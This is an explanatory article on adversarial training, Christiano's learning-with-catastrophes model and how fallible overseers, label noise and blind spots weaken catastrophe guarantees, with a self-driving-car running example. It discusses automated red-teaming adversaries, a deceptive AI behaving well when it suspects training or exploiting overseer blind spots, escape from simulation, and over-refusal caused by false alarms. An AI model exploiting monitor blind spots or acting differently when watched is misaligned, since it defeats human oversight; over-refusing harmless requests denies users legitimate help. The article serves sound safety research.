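# Fallible overseers and catastrophe guarantees in adversarial training

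## What does adversarial training promise about catastrophes?

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning systems more reliable. An adversary, which may be a person or another program, searches for inputs on which a system behaves badly, and the developers train the system on those inputs. The method was developed in image recognition, where researchers had found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mistake one object for another. AI safety researchers have the more ambitious aim of using it to produce a system that never does certain things, even in new situations.

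In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set out conditions under which the method could deliver that. Christiano defined a *catastrophe* as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once, and gave the example of a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. For simplicity, we will count the speeding itself as the catastrophe, whether or not anyone is in the road. How bad an event must be to count as a catastrophe is a choice, and it doesn't affect the mathematics. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, classes a car hitting a pedestrian as merely undesirable in a footnote and reserves the word "catastrophe" for things like the end of all life on Earth.

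The car's driving software is the *learner*, the system in training. One drive is an episode, and its *transcript* records everything the cameras and sensors took in and every command to the throttle, brakes and steering. The *overseer*, perhaps a quality-assurance analyst with a speed log and a map, reads transcripts and judges whether each one is catastrophic. An overseer who never makes a mistake is an *oracle*. The *adversary* invents streets, weather and traffic to try to get the car to speed. A *policy* is a rule that determines what the car does in any situation.

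### Why a good average falls short

Most guarantees in machine learning are average-case guarantees, which means the system goes wrong rarely, or mildly, across the cases it meets. A worst-case guarantee covers every case, however rare. Suppose the car speeds only under a particular mix of low sun and worn road markings, which comes up on one drive in ten million. A test of a million random drives would have about a nine in ten chance of missing the problem, but in a fleet making ten million drives a day, a car would speed about once a day. The Alignment Research Center worries more generally that training AI systems for good average performance can leave the chance of rare and very harmful events more or less uncontrolled.

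Theorists in online learning, the study of systems that learn on the job, usually score a learner by its *regret*, the gap between its total reward and that of the best policy it could have followed. In a typical theorem, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks to zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that this goal assumes catastrophe is impossible, because it allows any number of mistakes, however severe, as long as the average keeps shrinking. For example, if the chance of catastrophe on each of n drives is one over the square root of n, the risk per drive goes to zero as n grows. But at 10,000 drives that risk is still 1%, and the chance of getting through all of them without a catastrophe is 0.99 to the power 10,000, or about 2 in 10^44. Keeping the total risk to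 1% over the same drives would require a risk of about one in a million on each. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total chance of catastrophe to go to zero, whereas theorists usually require this only of the average regret.

The assumption that every error is recoverable comes in several forms. Some theorems limit how bad a single reward can be. Others assume that the world resets after each episode, or that the learner can get from any state to any other. None of these assumptions fits a car on a street. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) observes that careful driving afterwards cannot make up for a deadly crash.

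A bound on average performance can be enough when no small number of decisions can do much damage, a setting called *low-stakes*. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, bases its safety argument for an AI research assistant on a bound on the share of the assistant's outputs that are bad. The argument works only because the assistant's setting is low-stakes. One copy works for perhaps twelve hours in a data centre with no outside connection, and then the developers reset the data centre. Given a perfect training objective, the assistant could come within the order of ρk√T of an aligned system's total value, where ρ is the most damage any one decision can do, k is the delay before retraining, and T is the number of decisions. On a residential street, one decision can kill someone, so ρ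 is too large for the bound to be reassuring.

### A ceiling on the number of mistakes

A *mistake bound* is a proven limit on the total number of errors a learner makes before it has learned, whatever order the examples come in. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, developed the theory of such bounds, using a model close to one that Barzdin and Freivald discussed in 1972. These bounds are useful for adversarial training because they hold for any order, whereas a bound that held only for randomly drawn examples would no longer apply once an adversary started picking them.

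The *halving algorithm* has the simplest mistake bound. Suppose each drive involves one decision, to accelerate or to hold back, and the learner starts with a list of N candidate policies. One of them is always right, but the learner doesn't know which. In each situation, the learner takes the action that most of the policies still on the list would choose. If that action is a mistake, it removes every policy that would have chosen it.

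Each time the learner makes a mistake, at least half the policies on the list voted for the wrong decision and are removed, so after m mistakes at most N/2^m policies remain. The right policy never votes for a mistake, so it always stays on the list. N/2^m is therefore at least 1, which means m is at most log2 N. The learner makes at most 10 mistakes with 1,024 candidate policies and at most 19 with a million.

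For some lists the true figure is much lower. If each candidate forbids speeding in exactly one place, a different place for each, the first mistake reveals the right policy, so the learner makes at most one. For other lists the logarithm can't be improved. Suppose each of the 1,024 policies holds back on streets narrower than some width, with a different width for each policy. An adversary who keeps asking about the middle of the remaining range, and declares the learner wrong each time, can force any deterministic learner to make ten mistakes. The learner also needs no feedback when it is right, because Littlestone's proof works unchanged if the list is altered only after mistakes.

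A bound of ten mistakes would still allow ten catastrophes on the road. The bound also doesn't determine when the mistakes happen. An adversary could show the car the same easy street a million times before showing it something new, so a long clean record is no sign that the learner has finished making mistakes. Liaw and Plaut describe a choice between two untried actions, one with an unboundedly good result and the other with an unboundedly bad one. A learner that can find out which is which only by trying them has to guess. Christiano's model deals with these problems by moving the mistakes into invented situations, where an overseer recognises them and nobody gets hurt.

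### Learning with catastrophes

In the model, which Christiano called learning with catastrophes, the learner goes through a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, an oracle can judge any transcript, including transcripts of drives that never took place, so training can begin before the car is on the road. Once the car is driving, the learner can't consult the oracle, because no analyst has time to review each press of the throttle. The learner fails if even one real drive produces a catastrophic transcript. An algorithm's performance therefore has two measures, the probability of such a failure and the total reward if there is none. A variant of the model has a separate training phase, in which catastrophes carry no penalty and only later behaviour counts.

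The oracle flags a transcript only if the learner made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, the kind a car should be able to handle. Both conditions are necessary. If the oracle judged only outcomes, an adversary could always invent a world in which the bad outcome happens whatever the car does, and no policy would be safe. If implausible observations counted, the adversary could win with a village street that every map, sign and camera shows as a motorway.

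Christiano also assumes that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript in any world. The goal is for the learner to do about as well as the best of these policies. The comparison excludes a policy that scores higher by occasionally racing past a school.

Given unlimited calls to the oracle, there is a recipe for hardening any competent learner. Before each real episode, the developers run this loop:

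1. Run the learner in every possible environment and show each transcript to the oracle.
2. If the oracle flags a transcript, add it to the learner's training data with a reward of −1, and go back to step 1.
3. If the oracle flags nothing, go ahead with the real episode.

The loop has to end, for the same reason that the halving algorithm stops making mistakes. Every flagged transcript is an error by the learner, and the mistake bound limits how many errors the learner can make. With 1,024 candidate policies and one decision per drive, the search finds at most ten catastrophic transcripts, so the eleventh search, at the latest, finds none. Littlestone proved the classical form of this result decades earlier. In that version, a learner submits its current hypothesis to a teacher, who either confirms it or returns a counterexample, and the number of submissions is at most the mistake bound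 plus one. Christiano's version of the bound is the time the learner needs to learn an optimal catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of real episodes.

The guarantee comes from the last search, which covered every environment, including the real street, and found none where the learner speeds. If the learner behaves on the real street as it did in the search, it will not speed there. A learner that acts at random might behave differently. The guarantee holds even for odd or rare streets, and it requires no assumption about how often each kind of street occurs.

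### From exhaustive search to an adversary

Nobody can run step 1, because there are too many possible drives to check. Suppose a drive has 100 moments at which one of two things can happen. That makes 2^100 possible drives, about 10^30, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years. Christiano called this exponential search the big problem with the algorithm and proposed an approximation that uses adversarial training.

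The approximation is a game in which the learner plays the car and the adversary plays everything else, taking turns until they have produced a transcript. If the oracle flags the transcript, it goes into the learner's training data with a reward of −1 and into the adversary's with a reward of +1, and the count of consecutive unflagged games resets to zero. Otherwise, the adversary gets a reward of −1 and the count goes up by one. When the count reaches a set number, the learner moves on to a real episode. The rewards are meant to make the adversary better at finding failures as the learner gets better at avoiding them. The hope is that the real world cannot produce a catastrophe once a skilled adversary no longer can.

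That is much weaker than an exhaustive search that finds nothing. An adversary that wins one game in a thousand will still go a thousand games without a win about 37% of the time. More seriously, the count measures how often this adversary succeeds, and the street may hold situations that it would never generate. Christiano later illustrated the difficulty by supposing that the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find. At that rate, a year of searching finds about two dozen failures, and a thousand years only about ten more. The real world is far more complex than any training procedure and can expose failures that the search missed.

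Christiano also called the idea *red teams*, and later narrowed that term to a group of people, or a powerful AI that one hopes is aligned, acting as the adversary. He did so in a comment on *Online Learning 2*, a write-up of an idea of Jessica Taylor's that gives some measure of how good an adversary has to be. In that setting, a learner tries out policies during an exploration phase, when catastrophes do no harm, and then has to settle on one. If it samples everyday inputs, the number of trials depends on 1/τ, where τ is the tiny risk of catastrophe that the developers will tolerate. If it samples from a guess about where the catastrophes lie, the number depends instead on a constant a, which limits how far off the guess may be. The guess must give every input at least 1/a of the weight it has among the truly catastrophic ones. If the tolerance is one in a billion and the guess is off by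 at most a factor of a thousand, the figure that determines the number of trials drops from a billion to a thousand.

The large saving depends on the guess being that good for every policy and every input, which would be very tricky to arrange, according to the write-up. An adversary that gives no weight to low sun on worn markings fails this condition. The scheme also assumes that exploration is harmless, which would be false if a system could get out of its simulation.

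### What the promise rests on

The argument assumes that the learner can learn a safe policy, that the adversary is good enough to find the failures that would occur in the real world, and that the overseer labels every transcript correctly.

It is easy to name a safe policy for the car, since a parked car never speeds. It is harder to ensure that the policy is also useful and that the learner finds it. Adversarial training might converge very slowly or not at all on the neural networks in use today, which lack the kind of proof that the halving algorithm has. Christiano thought such convergence problems were much less likely to make the project fail than a weak adversary was.

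The adversary has drawn more attention. The Alignment Research Center lists ways a system can behave catastrophically after adversarial training. Ordinary users may come across inputs that the red team never considered. Hostile users may search for such inputs with more resources than the developers had. An intelligent system may also behave well precisely when it suspects that it is in training. Christiano did not think that adversarial training could work on its own, but it seemed to him that it could be combined with other techniques, such as methods for inspecting the inside of a model.

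Each halving of the list relied on the overseer giving a true label. The empty search at the end did too, since it can't show that no catastrophe exists unless the overseer would have recognised one. Christiano thought a human judge might be good enough for weak systems, but he did not expect this to hold in general, because a powerful system could take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive. The model therefore requires the overseer to be a team of humans and AI systems that is more competent than the learner and can find out what the learner knows about its own actions. Christiano calls the problem of finding this out informed oversight. In the car example, an analyst can read 65 mph off a log. In the Alignment Research Center's example, an engineering assistant must never suggest a design that leads to large-scale harm, so the overseer has to understand the design.

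## What goes wrong in the guarantee when the overseer mislabels?

Let C be the set of transcripts that are catastrophic, and O the set that the overseer flags. For an oracle, the two sets are the same. A real overseer can make two kinds of error. A *miss* is a transcript of a catastrophe that the overseer passes, so it is in C but not in O. A *false alarm* is a transcript of a safe drive that the overseer flags, so it is in O but not in C. We assume for now that the overseer always gives the same transcript the same label. If the labels varied between readings, the developers could ask again, which would change the mathematics.

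### The loop still ends, but it proves something about O

In the hardening loop, the developers search for transcripts in O and train the learner on them until none is left. This procedure doesn't use C. The loop still ends, by the same mistake bound as before, provided that the learner is competent and there is at least one policy that the overseer never flags in any environment.

The last search then shows that the learner produces no transcript in O, on the real street or elsewhere. This rules out catastrophe only if C lies inside O. Otherwise, the chance of a catastrophe on a real drive is the chance that its transcript falls in C but outside O.

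Running more rounds does not change that chance, because another round would repeat a search that has already found nothing, with the same overseer reading the same transcripts. A transcript enters the training data with a penalty only if the overseer flags it, so the penalised transcripts would include none from C outside O, however many there were. The learner might still avoid some of those catastrophes by generalising from the ones it was penalised for, but the loop doesn't check whether it does.

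Of the 1,024 policies from the halving algorithm, let policy k be the one that holds back on streets narrower than k centimetres and accelerates on all others. Suppose the residential streets are exactly those narrower than seven metres, so policy 700 is the right one. The analyst, however, follows a guideline that treats anything 6.5 metres or wider as a main road. Speeding on a 6.8-metre residential street is then a catastrophe that the analyst labels as safe every time. A set of catastrophes that the overseer always misses is called a *blind spot*.

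The analyst never flags policies 650 to 1,024. Fifty of these, 650 to 699, speed on some residential streets. With this analyst, the learner's goal becomes matching the best policy that the analyst never flags, rather than the best catastrophe-free policy. If faster drives earn more reward, the best unflagged policy is 650. Flags penalise speeding on streets narrower than 6.5 metres, and lost reward penalises not speeding on wider ones, so the learner gets the feedback it would get if policy 650 were right. The halving algorithm makes at most ten mistakes, counted as departures from policy 650. After the last one, the car speeds on every residential street it reaches that is between 6.5 and 7 metres wide.

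How much this matters depends on how often real drives end in a catastrophe that the overseer would have passed. Suppose one drive in a million does. Over 10,000 drives, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is about 1%. Over ten million drives, it is more than 99.99%. The training records would look the same in either case, and the same as they would with an oracle, because a search that finds nothing doesn't record what the overseer missed.

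### The reward rule steers the adversary away from blind spots

An exhaustive search would keep showing the overseer the catastrophic transcripts it misses. The practical version of the loop replaces that search with a trained adversary, which does not keep showing them. In Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (first posted in 2016, reposted in 2019), the adversary gets +1 for a transcript the overseer flags and −1 for any other, so a real catastrophe that the overseer misses earns the adversary −1, the same as a harmless transcript.

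Suppose the adversary has found two kinds of street. In narrow lanes with low sun, the car speeds in one game out of twenty, and the analyst catches it each time. On 6.8-metre residential streets, the car speeds in every game and the analyst never objects. The adversary earns an average of 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9 per game in the lanes and −1 on the wider streets. If an oracle labelled the games, the wider streets would earn it +1. Training therefore moves the adversary away from the streets where the car always speeds and towards the lanes where it rarely does. A better analyst hired later to review the last few thousand games might find no wide streets among them.

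The same rule gives the adversary +1 for a false alarm, so it also draws the adversary towards safe transcripts that the overseer wrongly flags. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of attacks on language models, provides evidence of this. Human labellers rated 6,642 responses that a language-model judge had scored as harmful. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts at a request and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, its success rate was the highest of the attacks by the judge's count but the lowest after correcting for the judge's false alarms. The human ratings also showed no clear rise in harmfulness as the attacks progressed. The labellers saw only responses that the first judge had flagged, so the study does not measure how many harmful responses that judge missed. Its finding that four other judges did little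 better than chance likewise applies only to these flagged responses.

OpenAI now trains adversaries on a similar principle at a large scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that earns reward for making another model fail, for instance by getting it to obey instructions planted in a web page. The model under attack earns reward for resisting and finishing its original task. Attacks that break the rules, for example by altering something a real attacker could not reach, earn zero reward.

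How far O departs from C in such a system depends on the task. A program can check exactly whether a model has revealed a PIN. For requests for dangerous advice, GPT-Red's training uses a rubric that scores how close an answer comes to a maximally harmful one, so the attacker gets no reward for finding harm that the rubric overlooks. On one set of attacks written by people, the grader recorded one success against OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and human inspection showed that the grader was wrong. Checking recorded successes can correct false alarms but not misses, because misses aren't recorded as successes.

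An adversary may not even cover all of O. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, warn that an attacker trained against a typical content-safety classifier might learn only to elicit profanity, even though the classifier can recognise other kinds of harm. They add that most data for such classifiers includes few or no examples of newer dangers like malware generation and data theft. The developers could then see a long run of failed attacks that covers only the easiest part of what the overseer can recognise.

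One remedy is to reward the adversary for finding the overseer's mistakes. In *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the overseer is a reward model, which is trained to score a language model's answers during training. The paper criticises earlier methods for treating the reward model as a perfect evaluator or for repairing it in isolation. It separates harmful answers that the reward model penalises from those it approves. Within the second group, it identifies the answers that the language model actually produces, which are the catastrophes in C outside O.

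The search rule in ARES directly favours attacks that produce harmful answers the reward model scores highly. When an attack succeeds, the program raises the weight of its ingredients by up to 20% according to how harmful a second judge rated the answer, and by up to another 20% according to how highly the reward model scored it.

This only works if something else detects the harm that the reward model missed. In ARES that is the second judge, and Liang and colleagues accept that its abilities limit the whole method. The method still misses catastrophes that both the reward model and the judge pass. After one round of repairs to both the reward model and the language model, the rate at which the search found failures fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. That is a large improvement, but neither figure includes harmful answers that the judge mistook for safe.

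### False alarms can leave no safe policy

False alarms can prevent the loop from finishing at all, whereas misses let it finish too easily. Suppose that in thick fog the analyst flags driving on as reckless and also flags stopping, because the car might be hit from behind. Every policy then gets flagged in the fog, so the loop has no flag-free policy to converge to. Each search turns up the fog again, the learner takes another penalty, and the car never gets to its first real drive. An adversary would also settle on the fog, since it gets +1 there every time and would not need to look for real catastrophes elsewhere.

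To prevent this, Christiano allows a flag only when the decision is catastrophically bad and the observations are plausible. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented on Christiano's post that an oracle of this kind covers only catastrophes that the learner could have foreseen, and that the post should have listed this as a requirement on the oracle. A fallible overseer can misjudge either condition, raising a false alarm if it blames the car for a deception that no driver could have seen through, or missing a catastrophe if it dismisses a strange but real street as implausible.

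Milder false alarms leave some policies unflagged, but perhaps only useless ones, such as staying parked. The equivalent for a language model is refusing harmless requests. Liang and colleagues measured this by leaving out the training examples that teach a model not to refuse too much. The refusal rate on a test of harmless requests rose from 10% to 19%, while the score on one safety benchmark rose from 0.97 to 0.99. They believe that trying to remove the last 4.3% of failures would similarly increase wrongful refusals, because the line between help and harm is unclear in many of those cases. They base this on reading the remaining failures and did not test it, and the model was small, with 1.7 billion parameters.

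In the halving algorithm, a single false alarm can ruin the result, because the algorithm drops the right policy from its list once the overseer flags an action that policy would choose.

In the earlier example with 1,024 policies, where policy 700 is the right one, suppose the analyst makes just one error. The car comes to a road eight metres wide. Policies 1 to 800 would accelerate and the other 224 would hold back, so the learner follows the majority and accelerates, which is correct. The analyst misreads the map and flags the acceleration as a mistake. The algorithm then removes all 800 policies that would have accelerated, including policy 700. The survivors, policies 801 to 1,024, never speed on a residential street, but they also crawl along every road between seven and eight metres wide. If the learner also counts needless crawling as a mistake, the algorithm removes all 224 survivors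 at the first 7.5-metre road, leaving no policies.

Wrongly flagging a cautious action is more dangerous. On a four-metre street, 624 policies hold back and 400 accelerate, so the car correctly holds back. This time the analyst flags it because they mistakenly believe the car was blocking an ambulance. The algorithm removes the 624 cautious policies, again including policy 700. The remaining 400 all speed on every street between four and seven metres wide, so the next correct flag on such a street removes all of them and leaves no policies.

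Littlestone and Warmuth (1992) pointed out in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* that if no policy on the list agrees with every label, the halving algorithm eventually removes them all and has nothing left to base its decisions on. Their algorithm reduces a policy's weight after an error instead of removing it, so it can tolerate some wrong labels.

A miss does less damage to the list of policies than a false alarm. If the car speeds and the analyst says nothing, the algorithm removes no policy, so the right one survives along with the wrong ones. An overseer can reduce misses by flagging anything doubtful. The Alignment Research Center considers this for an overseer built from a weaker but trusted AI system, which could flag any part of a proposed action that it doesn't understand. Widening O in this way adds false alarms, which the Center notes can undermine its estimates of how often a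 system behaves catastrophically. The Center wants to use these estimates to tell a harmless system from a deceptive one that slips up very rarely during training, but it can't do so if the harmless system triggers false alarms more often than the deceptive one slips up.

### How accurate must the overseer be?

The answer depends on how small a risk the developers are willing to accept. Two models written up after an idea of Jessica Taylor's put this into numbers. Both are *bandit* problems, in which a learner chooses repeatedly among several options and finds out about an option by trying it. In *Online Learning 2*, which is the simpler of the two, each option has a payoff:

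payoff = reward − risk / τ

The risk is the probability of a catastrophe, and τ is the risk the developers will tolerate in return for one unit of reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. τ can be as small as 10^-20, in which case even the maximum reward is not worth a risk greater than 10^-20.

The model assumes that the learner sees an option's true risk when it tries it, but in practice that figure might come from a human overseer. If an option has a reward of 1, the largest possible, and a true risk of 10^-6, its payoff is about −10^14, because the risk is divided by 10^-20. If the overseer reports no risk, the payoff appears to be 1, and no other option can beat it. Over-reporting is also dangerous. If the overseer reports a risk of 10^-6 for the only safe option, an option with a true risk of 10^-7 looks better.

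Payoffs this extreme also make learning slow. The number of trials the standard method needs grows with the square of 1/τ, which is 10^40 here. *Online Learning 2* therefore limits the penalty for risk and has the learner sample from a guess about where the catastrophes lie. It calls the accuracy this guess needs a "grain of truth". If the guess is off by at most a factor of a thousand, the 10^40 drops to about a million. The model also assumes that the learner knows how often each situation comes up in deployment, and that one option carries no risk in any situation.

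The riskless option makes it safe to limit the penalty. Its payoff is never negative, so any option within a small margin ε of the best has a payoff above −ε. Since the reward is at most 1, the penalty on that option must be less than 1 + ε. The limit is set high enough that it hasn't reduced this penalty, so the option's risk must be below (1 + ε)τ.

With a fallible overseer, the same proof bounds only the reported risk. The true risk can be as high as (1 + ε)τ plus whatever risk the overseer missed. If τ is 10^-20 and the overseer missed a risk of 10^-6, the true risk can be about 10^-6. The grain of truth assumption doesn't help, because the learner can compare its guess only with reported risks and so can't distinguish a risk the overseer missed from no risk at all.

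A follow-up model lets an adversary choose the rewards and risks at each of T steps. The learner picks an option and randomly decides whether to explore, which reveals the reward and risk but earns nothing, or deploy, which earns the payoff without revealing it. The model again requires a riskless option. It also requires estimates of how often the learner should explore that are never below the ideal probability, min(1, risk / (zτ)), where z is the loss from catastrophes that the developers will tolerate. The total of these estimates must be within a constant factor of the ideal total.

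Under these assumptions, the regret and the number of exploration steps are both, with high probability, at most on the order of T^(5/6), and neither bound depends on τ. Leaving out constants, T^(5/6) is 10^10 for a trillion steps, or 1% of them. Cutting that share to a tenth takes a million times as many steps. But the payoff includes the penalty for risk, so a bound on regret also limits catastrophes. At a tolerance of 10^-20, the total risk over a trillion steps is about 10^-8.

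To illustrate how a blind spot affects that figure, suppose one option has the highest reward and a true risk of 10^-6, but the overseer reports no risk. For a trillion steps, z is 100 in the model, so the learner should ideally explore this option with probability 1 and never deploy it. An estimate of zero cuts exploration to the model's minimum rate of 1%. Exploration doesn't reveal the risk, because the overseer sees none there either. If the learner chooses this option throughout, it deploys it in 99% of the steps, and the expected number of catastrophes is about a million.

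The result is this bad because the overseer misses every case. Suppose instead that the overseer recognises one in a million of the option's catastrophes. The reported risk is then 10^-12, which gives a payoff of about −10^8, and the learner should reject the option. With this tolerance, recognising more than one in 10^14 would be enough. But even if the overseer recognises one in a million, ordinary trials of the option would produce only about one flag per trillion, so the learner would need either a very good guess about where to look or a way to estimate the risk without seeing an example.

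The Alignment Research Center is working on estimates of the second kind, based on a neural network's internal structure. When it published the proposal, its methods had not yet beaten simpler baselines in experiments. It expects the estimates to be inaccurate if the overseer has a low chance of recognising a catastrophe, but thinks they could still separate deceptive systems from harmless ones. If the overseer can never recognise certain catastrophes, and a deceptive system knows which ones, the system could cause them while appearing harmless.

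## How much random label noise can the guarantee survive?

Suppose a different analyst has no blind spot but has lapses of attention. Each time this analyst reads a transcript, there is a 10% chance of a wrong label, regardless of what the transcript shows or how the analyst labelled it before. Such a mistake is a *random error*. A *systematic error*, like the one about 6.8-metre streets, recurs whenever the same kind of case comes up.

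### Asking again

If all errors are random, the developers can approximate an oracle by having the analyst read each transcript several times and taking the majority label. With a 10% error rate, the majority of 23 readings is wrong less than once in two million transcripts. For n readings the chance of error is at most 0.6^n, so a much stricter requirement takes only a few more readings. Suppose the hardening loop goes through ten billion transcripts, and the developers want a 99% chance that every label is right. Each label can then have at most a one-in-a-trillion chance of being wrong, and 55 readings per transcript are enough to achieve this. With 99% probability, Christiano's argument then works as it did with an oracle.

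Few developers could pay for 55 readings of everything, and many decisions are never read. Christiano worked out the effect of leaving decisions unchecked in the Arbital post *Handling adversarial errors*. If an overseer checks a random 1% of decisions, a learner that has something wrong makes an average of 99 bad decisions before the one that gets corrected. A mistake bound of ten then allows about 1,000 bad decisions. In general, if the overseer notices each bad decision with probability q, a bound of M mistakes becomes about M/q bad decisions. The same formula applies to an analyst who reads everything but misses half the catastrophes at random, so a bound of ten mistakes becomes about 20 bad decisions.

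M/q is only the average number of bad decisions. With M at ten and q at 1%, the average is 1,000 and the standard deviation is about 315, so 1,500 bad decisions would not be very surprising. The learner also has to keep receiving corrections. Christiano pointed out that if developers train a system for a month and then release a fixed version, it may repeat the same error indefinitely, because q has dropped to zero.

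An overseer who checks every answer can still have a tiny q. In Christiano's example, someone asks an AI whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. The overseer asks the same question about each half of the range, tests whether the answers are consistent, and repeats the process on a randomly chosen half until only one number is left, which the overseer checks by hand. Suppose the AI's only error is to count 1 as a prime. Its answer to the original question is wrong every time, but all its answers are consistent, so the overseer finds the error only on reaching the number 1, which happens about once in 8,000 checks. Christiano concluded that an overseer needs a way to direct attention to the cases most likely to be surprising, which is the adversary's job in the hardening loop.

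### A limited number of wrong labels

The weighted majority algorithm of Littlestone and Warmuth starts every policy with a weight of 1 and takes the action whose supporting policies have the greater total weight. After a mistake, it halves the weight of each policy that chose the wrong action.

At each mistake, at least half the total weight was behind the wrong action, and half of that disappears, so the total falls to three quarters or less. After M mistakes it is at most N(3/4)^M. If m labels are wrong, the right policy has lost half its weight at most m times, so it still weighs at least (1/2)^m. The total can't be smaller than the weight of one policy, which gives

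M ≤ (m + log2 N) / log2(4/3), or about 2.41(m + log2 N).

With 1,024 policies and no wrong labels, the bound is 24 mistakes, compared with ten for the halving algorithm. One wrong label raises it to 26. The bound counts departures from the overseer's labels. The number of real mistakes can exceed that count by at most m, because a real mistake is left out only if the overseer wrongly approves it.

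The bound holds whichever labels are wrong, even if an adversary chose them. But m keeps growing if the overseer has a steady error rate. If 1% of labels are wrong, a million drives contain about 10,000 wrong labels, and the bound rises to about 24,000 mistakes. Guaranteeing a real error rate of one in a million this way would require an overseer who gets fewer than about three labels in ten million wrong. Reducing the weights more gently helps little, because it only lowers the factor of 2.41 towards 2.

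### When the errors fall at random

That figure is demanding because it allows for the worst possible placement of the errors. Randomly placed errors do far less damage, as Angluin and Laird showed in *Learning From Noisy Examples* (1988). In their model, cases are drawn at random from a fixed source, and each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the case and of the other labels. The learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels in its sample.

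A rule that is wrong on a share d of cases disagrees with a correct label d(1 − η) of the time and with a wrong one (1 − d)η of the time. Together these make η + d(1 − 2η). The right rule disagrees at the rate η, so any rule with an error above ε disagrees more often by at least ε(1 − 2η). As long as η is below one half, a large enough sample will reveal the gap. To find a rule with an error below ε, with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

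2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²) labels.

Random label noise multiplies the number of labels needed for the guarantee by 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the probability that a label is wrong. That is a factor of 1.6 if 10% of labels are wrong, 25 if 40% are, and 2,500 if 49% are.

For a target error of one in a million, 1,024 policies and 99% confidence, the developers would need about 11.5 million clean labels. With 10% noise, the formula above gives 38 trillion. Most of that increase comes from a loose proof. Angluin and Laird report that Laird had already replaced ε² by ε, which reduces the number to tens of millions. So the developers can reach one in a million with a very careless analyst, provided the mistakes are random and they can pay for the labels. They also need enough computing power to find the rule with the fewest disagreements, which Angluin and Laird proved is NP-complete even for some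 very simple kinds of rule.

The developers don't have to know η in advance. Angluin and Laird estimate it from the lowest rate at which any rule on the list disagrees with the labels. This estimate can be badly wrong if the errors are systematic. Policy 650 agrees with every label from the analyst who treated 6.5-metre streets as main roads, so the estimated noise is zero.

Error rates usually differ from case to case. *Bounded noise*, also called Massart noise, allows this but keeps every rate below some limit under one half. The right rule still has the fewest expected disagreements with the labels, because the correct label is the more likely one on every case. In *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, Diochnos (2026) lets an opponent decide whether to falsify a label each time a random draw gives it the chance. Even then, picking the rule with the fewest disagreements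 needs no more labels than it does under purely random noise.

The error rate has to be below one half in each case, not just on average. Angluin and Laird give an example, restated here with two kinds of residential street. The first kind makes up 10% of drives, and the analyst mislabels it 60% of the time. The second makes up the other 90%, and the analyst mislabels it 48% of the time. Overall, 49.2% of the labels are wrong. A rule that treats only the second kind as residential disagrees with 47.2% of the labels, so it fits them better than the right rule does, and the car learns to speed on the first kind. Taking the majority of many readings would make this worse, because the majority would almost always be wrong on the first kind.

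### When an opponent chooses the cases

Under *malicious noise*, an opponent can replace both the case and the label in some of the examples. Kearns and Li (1993) proved that if the opponent corrupts a share of ε/(1 + ε) or more, no learner can guarantee an error below ε. For a target error of one in a million, that threshold is one corrupted example in 1,000,001.

Diochnos proves this with two situations, an ordinary one that comes up with probability 1 − ε and a rare one that comes up with probability ε. Two rules agree on the ordinary situation and differ on the rare one, so a learner that chooses the wrong rule has an error of exactly ε. Whenever the opponent can corrupt an example, it shows the rare situation with the wrong label. If it corrupts a share η of the examples, the learner sees the rare situation with the right label at a rate of (1 − η)ε and with the wrong label at a rate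 of η. When η is ε/(1 + ε), the two rates are equal and the data look the same whichever rule is right, so a larger sample doesn't help. A learner that may randomise its answers can do somewhat better. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* describes one that tolerates almost 2ε/(1 + 2ε) on one class of problems, which is still about two in a million when ε is one in a million.

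The hardening loop lies between these models. Its adversary chooses the cases, whereas Angluin and Laird require them to come from a fixed source. But unlike the opponent in Kearns and Li's model, it doesn't choose the labels. If the analyst's errors are random and equally likely on every case, the adversary can't know which labels will be wrong, and rereading still works. If the error rate varies, the adversary has a reason to look for the cases with the highest rate, since it earns +1 for every false alarm.

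### Reinforcement learning with an unreliable checker

These theorems apply to a learner that picks a rule from a list, but a common way to train language models is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model attempts a question several times, a checker passes or fails each attempt, and training makes the passed attempts more likely. The checker is the overseer, so passing a bad attempt is a miss and failing a good one is a false alarm.

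Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed how random errors of both kinds affect this training. The result depends mainly on one number:

J = 1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate.

A perfect checker has a J of 1. A coin toss has a J of 0, and so does a checker that passes everything. Rad and colleagues study GRPO, a popular training method that compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, σ. Good outputs pass more often than bad ones by exactly J, so their average score is higher by J/σ. In the simplest version of the theory, the share of bad outputs, p, then changes over time as

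dp/dt = −λ(J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where λ is the learning rate. The last two factors are small when nearly all outputs are bad or nearly all are good, because there is then little to compare.

Everything else on the right is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is above 0, the share of bad outputs shrinks towards zero. If J is below 0, it grows until almost every output is bad. If J is 0, there is no systematic change. A checker that passes 60% of bad outputs and fails 30% of good ones still has a J of 0.1. The paper's "rate, not fate" claim is that training with such a checker leads, in theory, to the same result as training with a perfect one, only more slowly.

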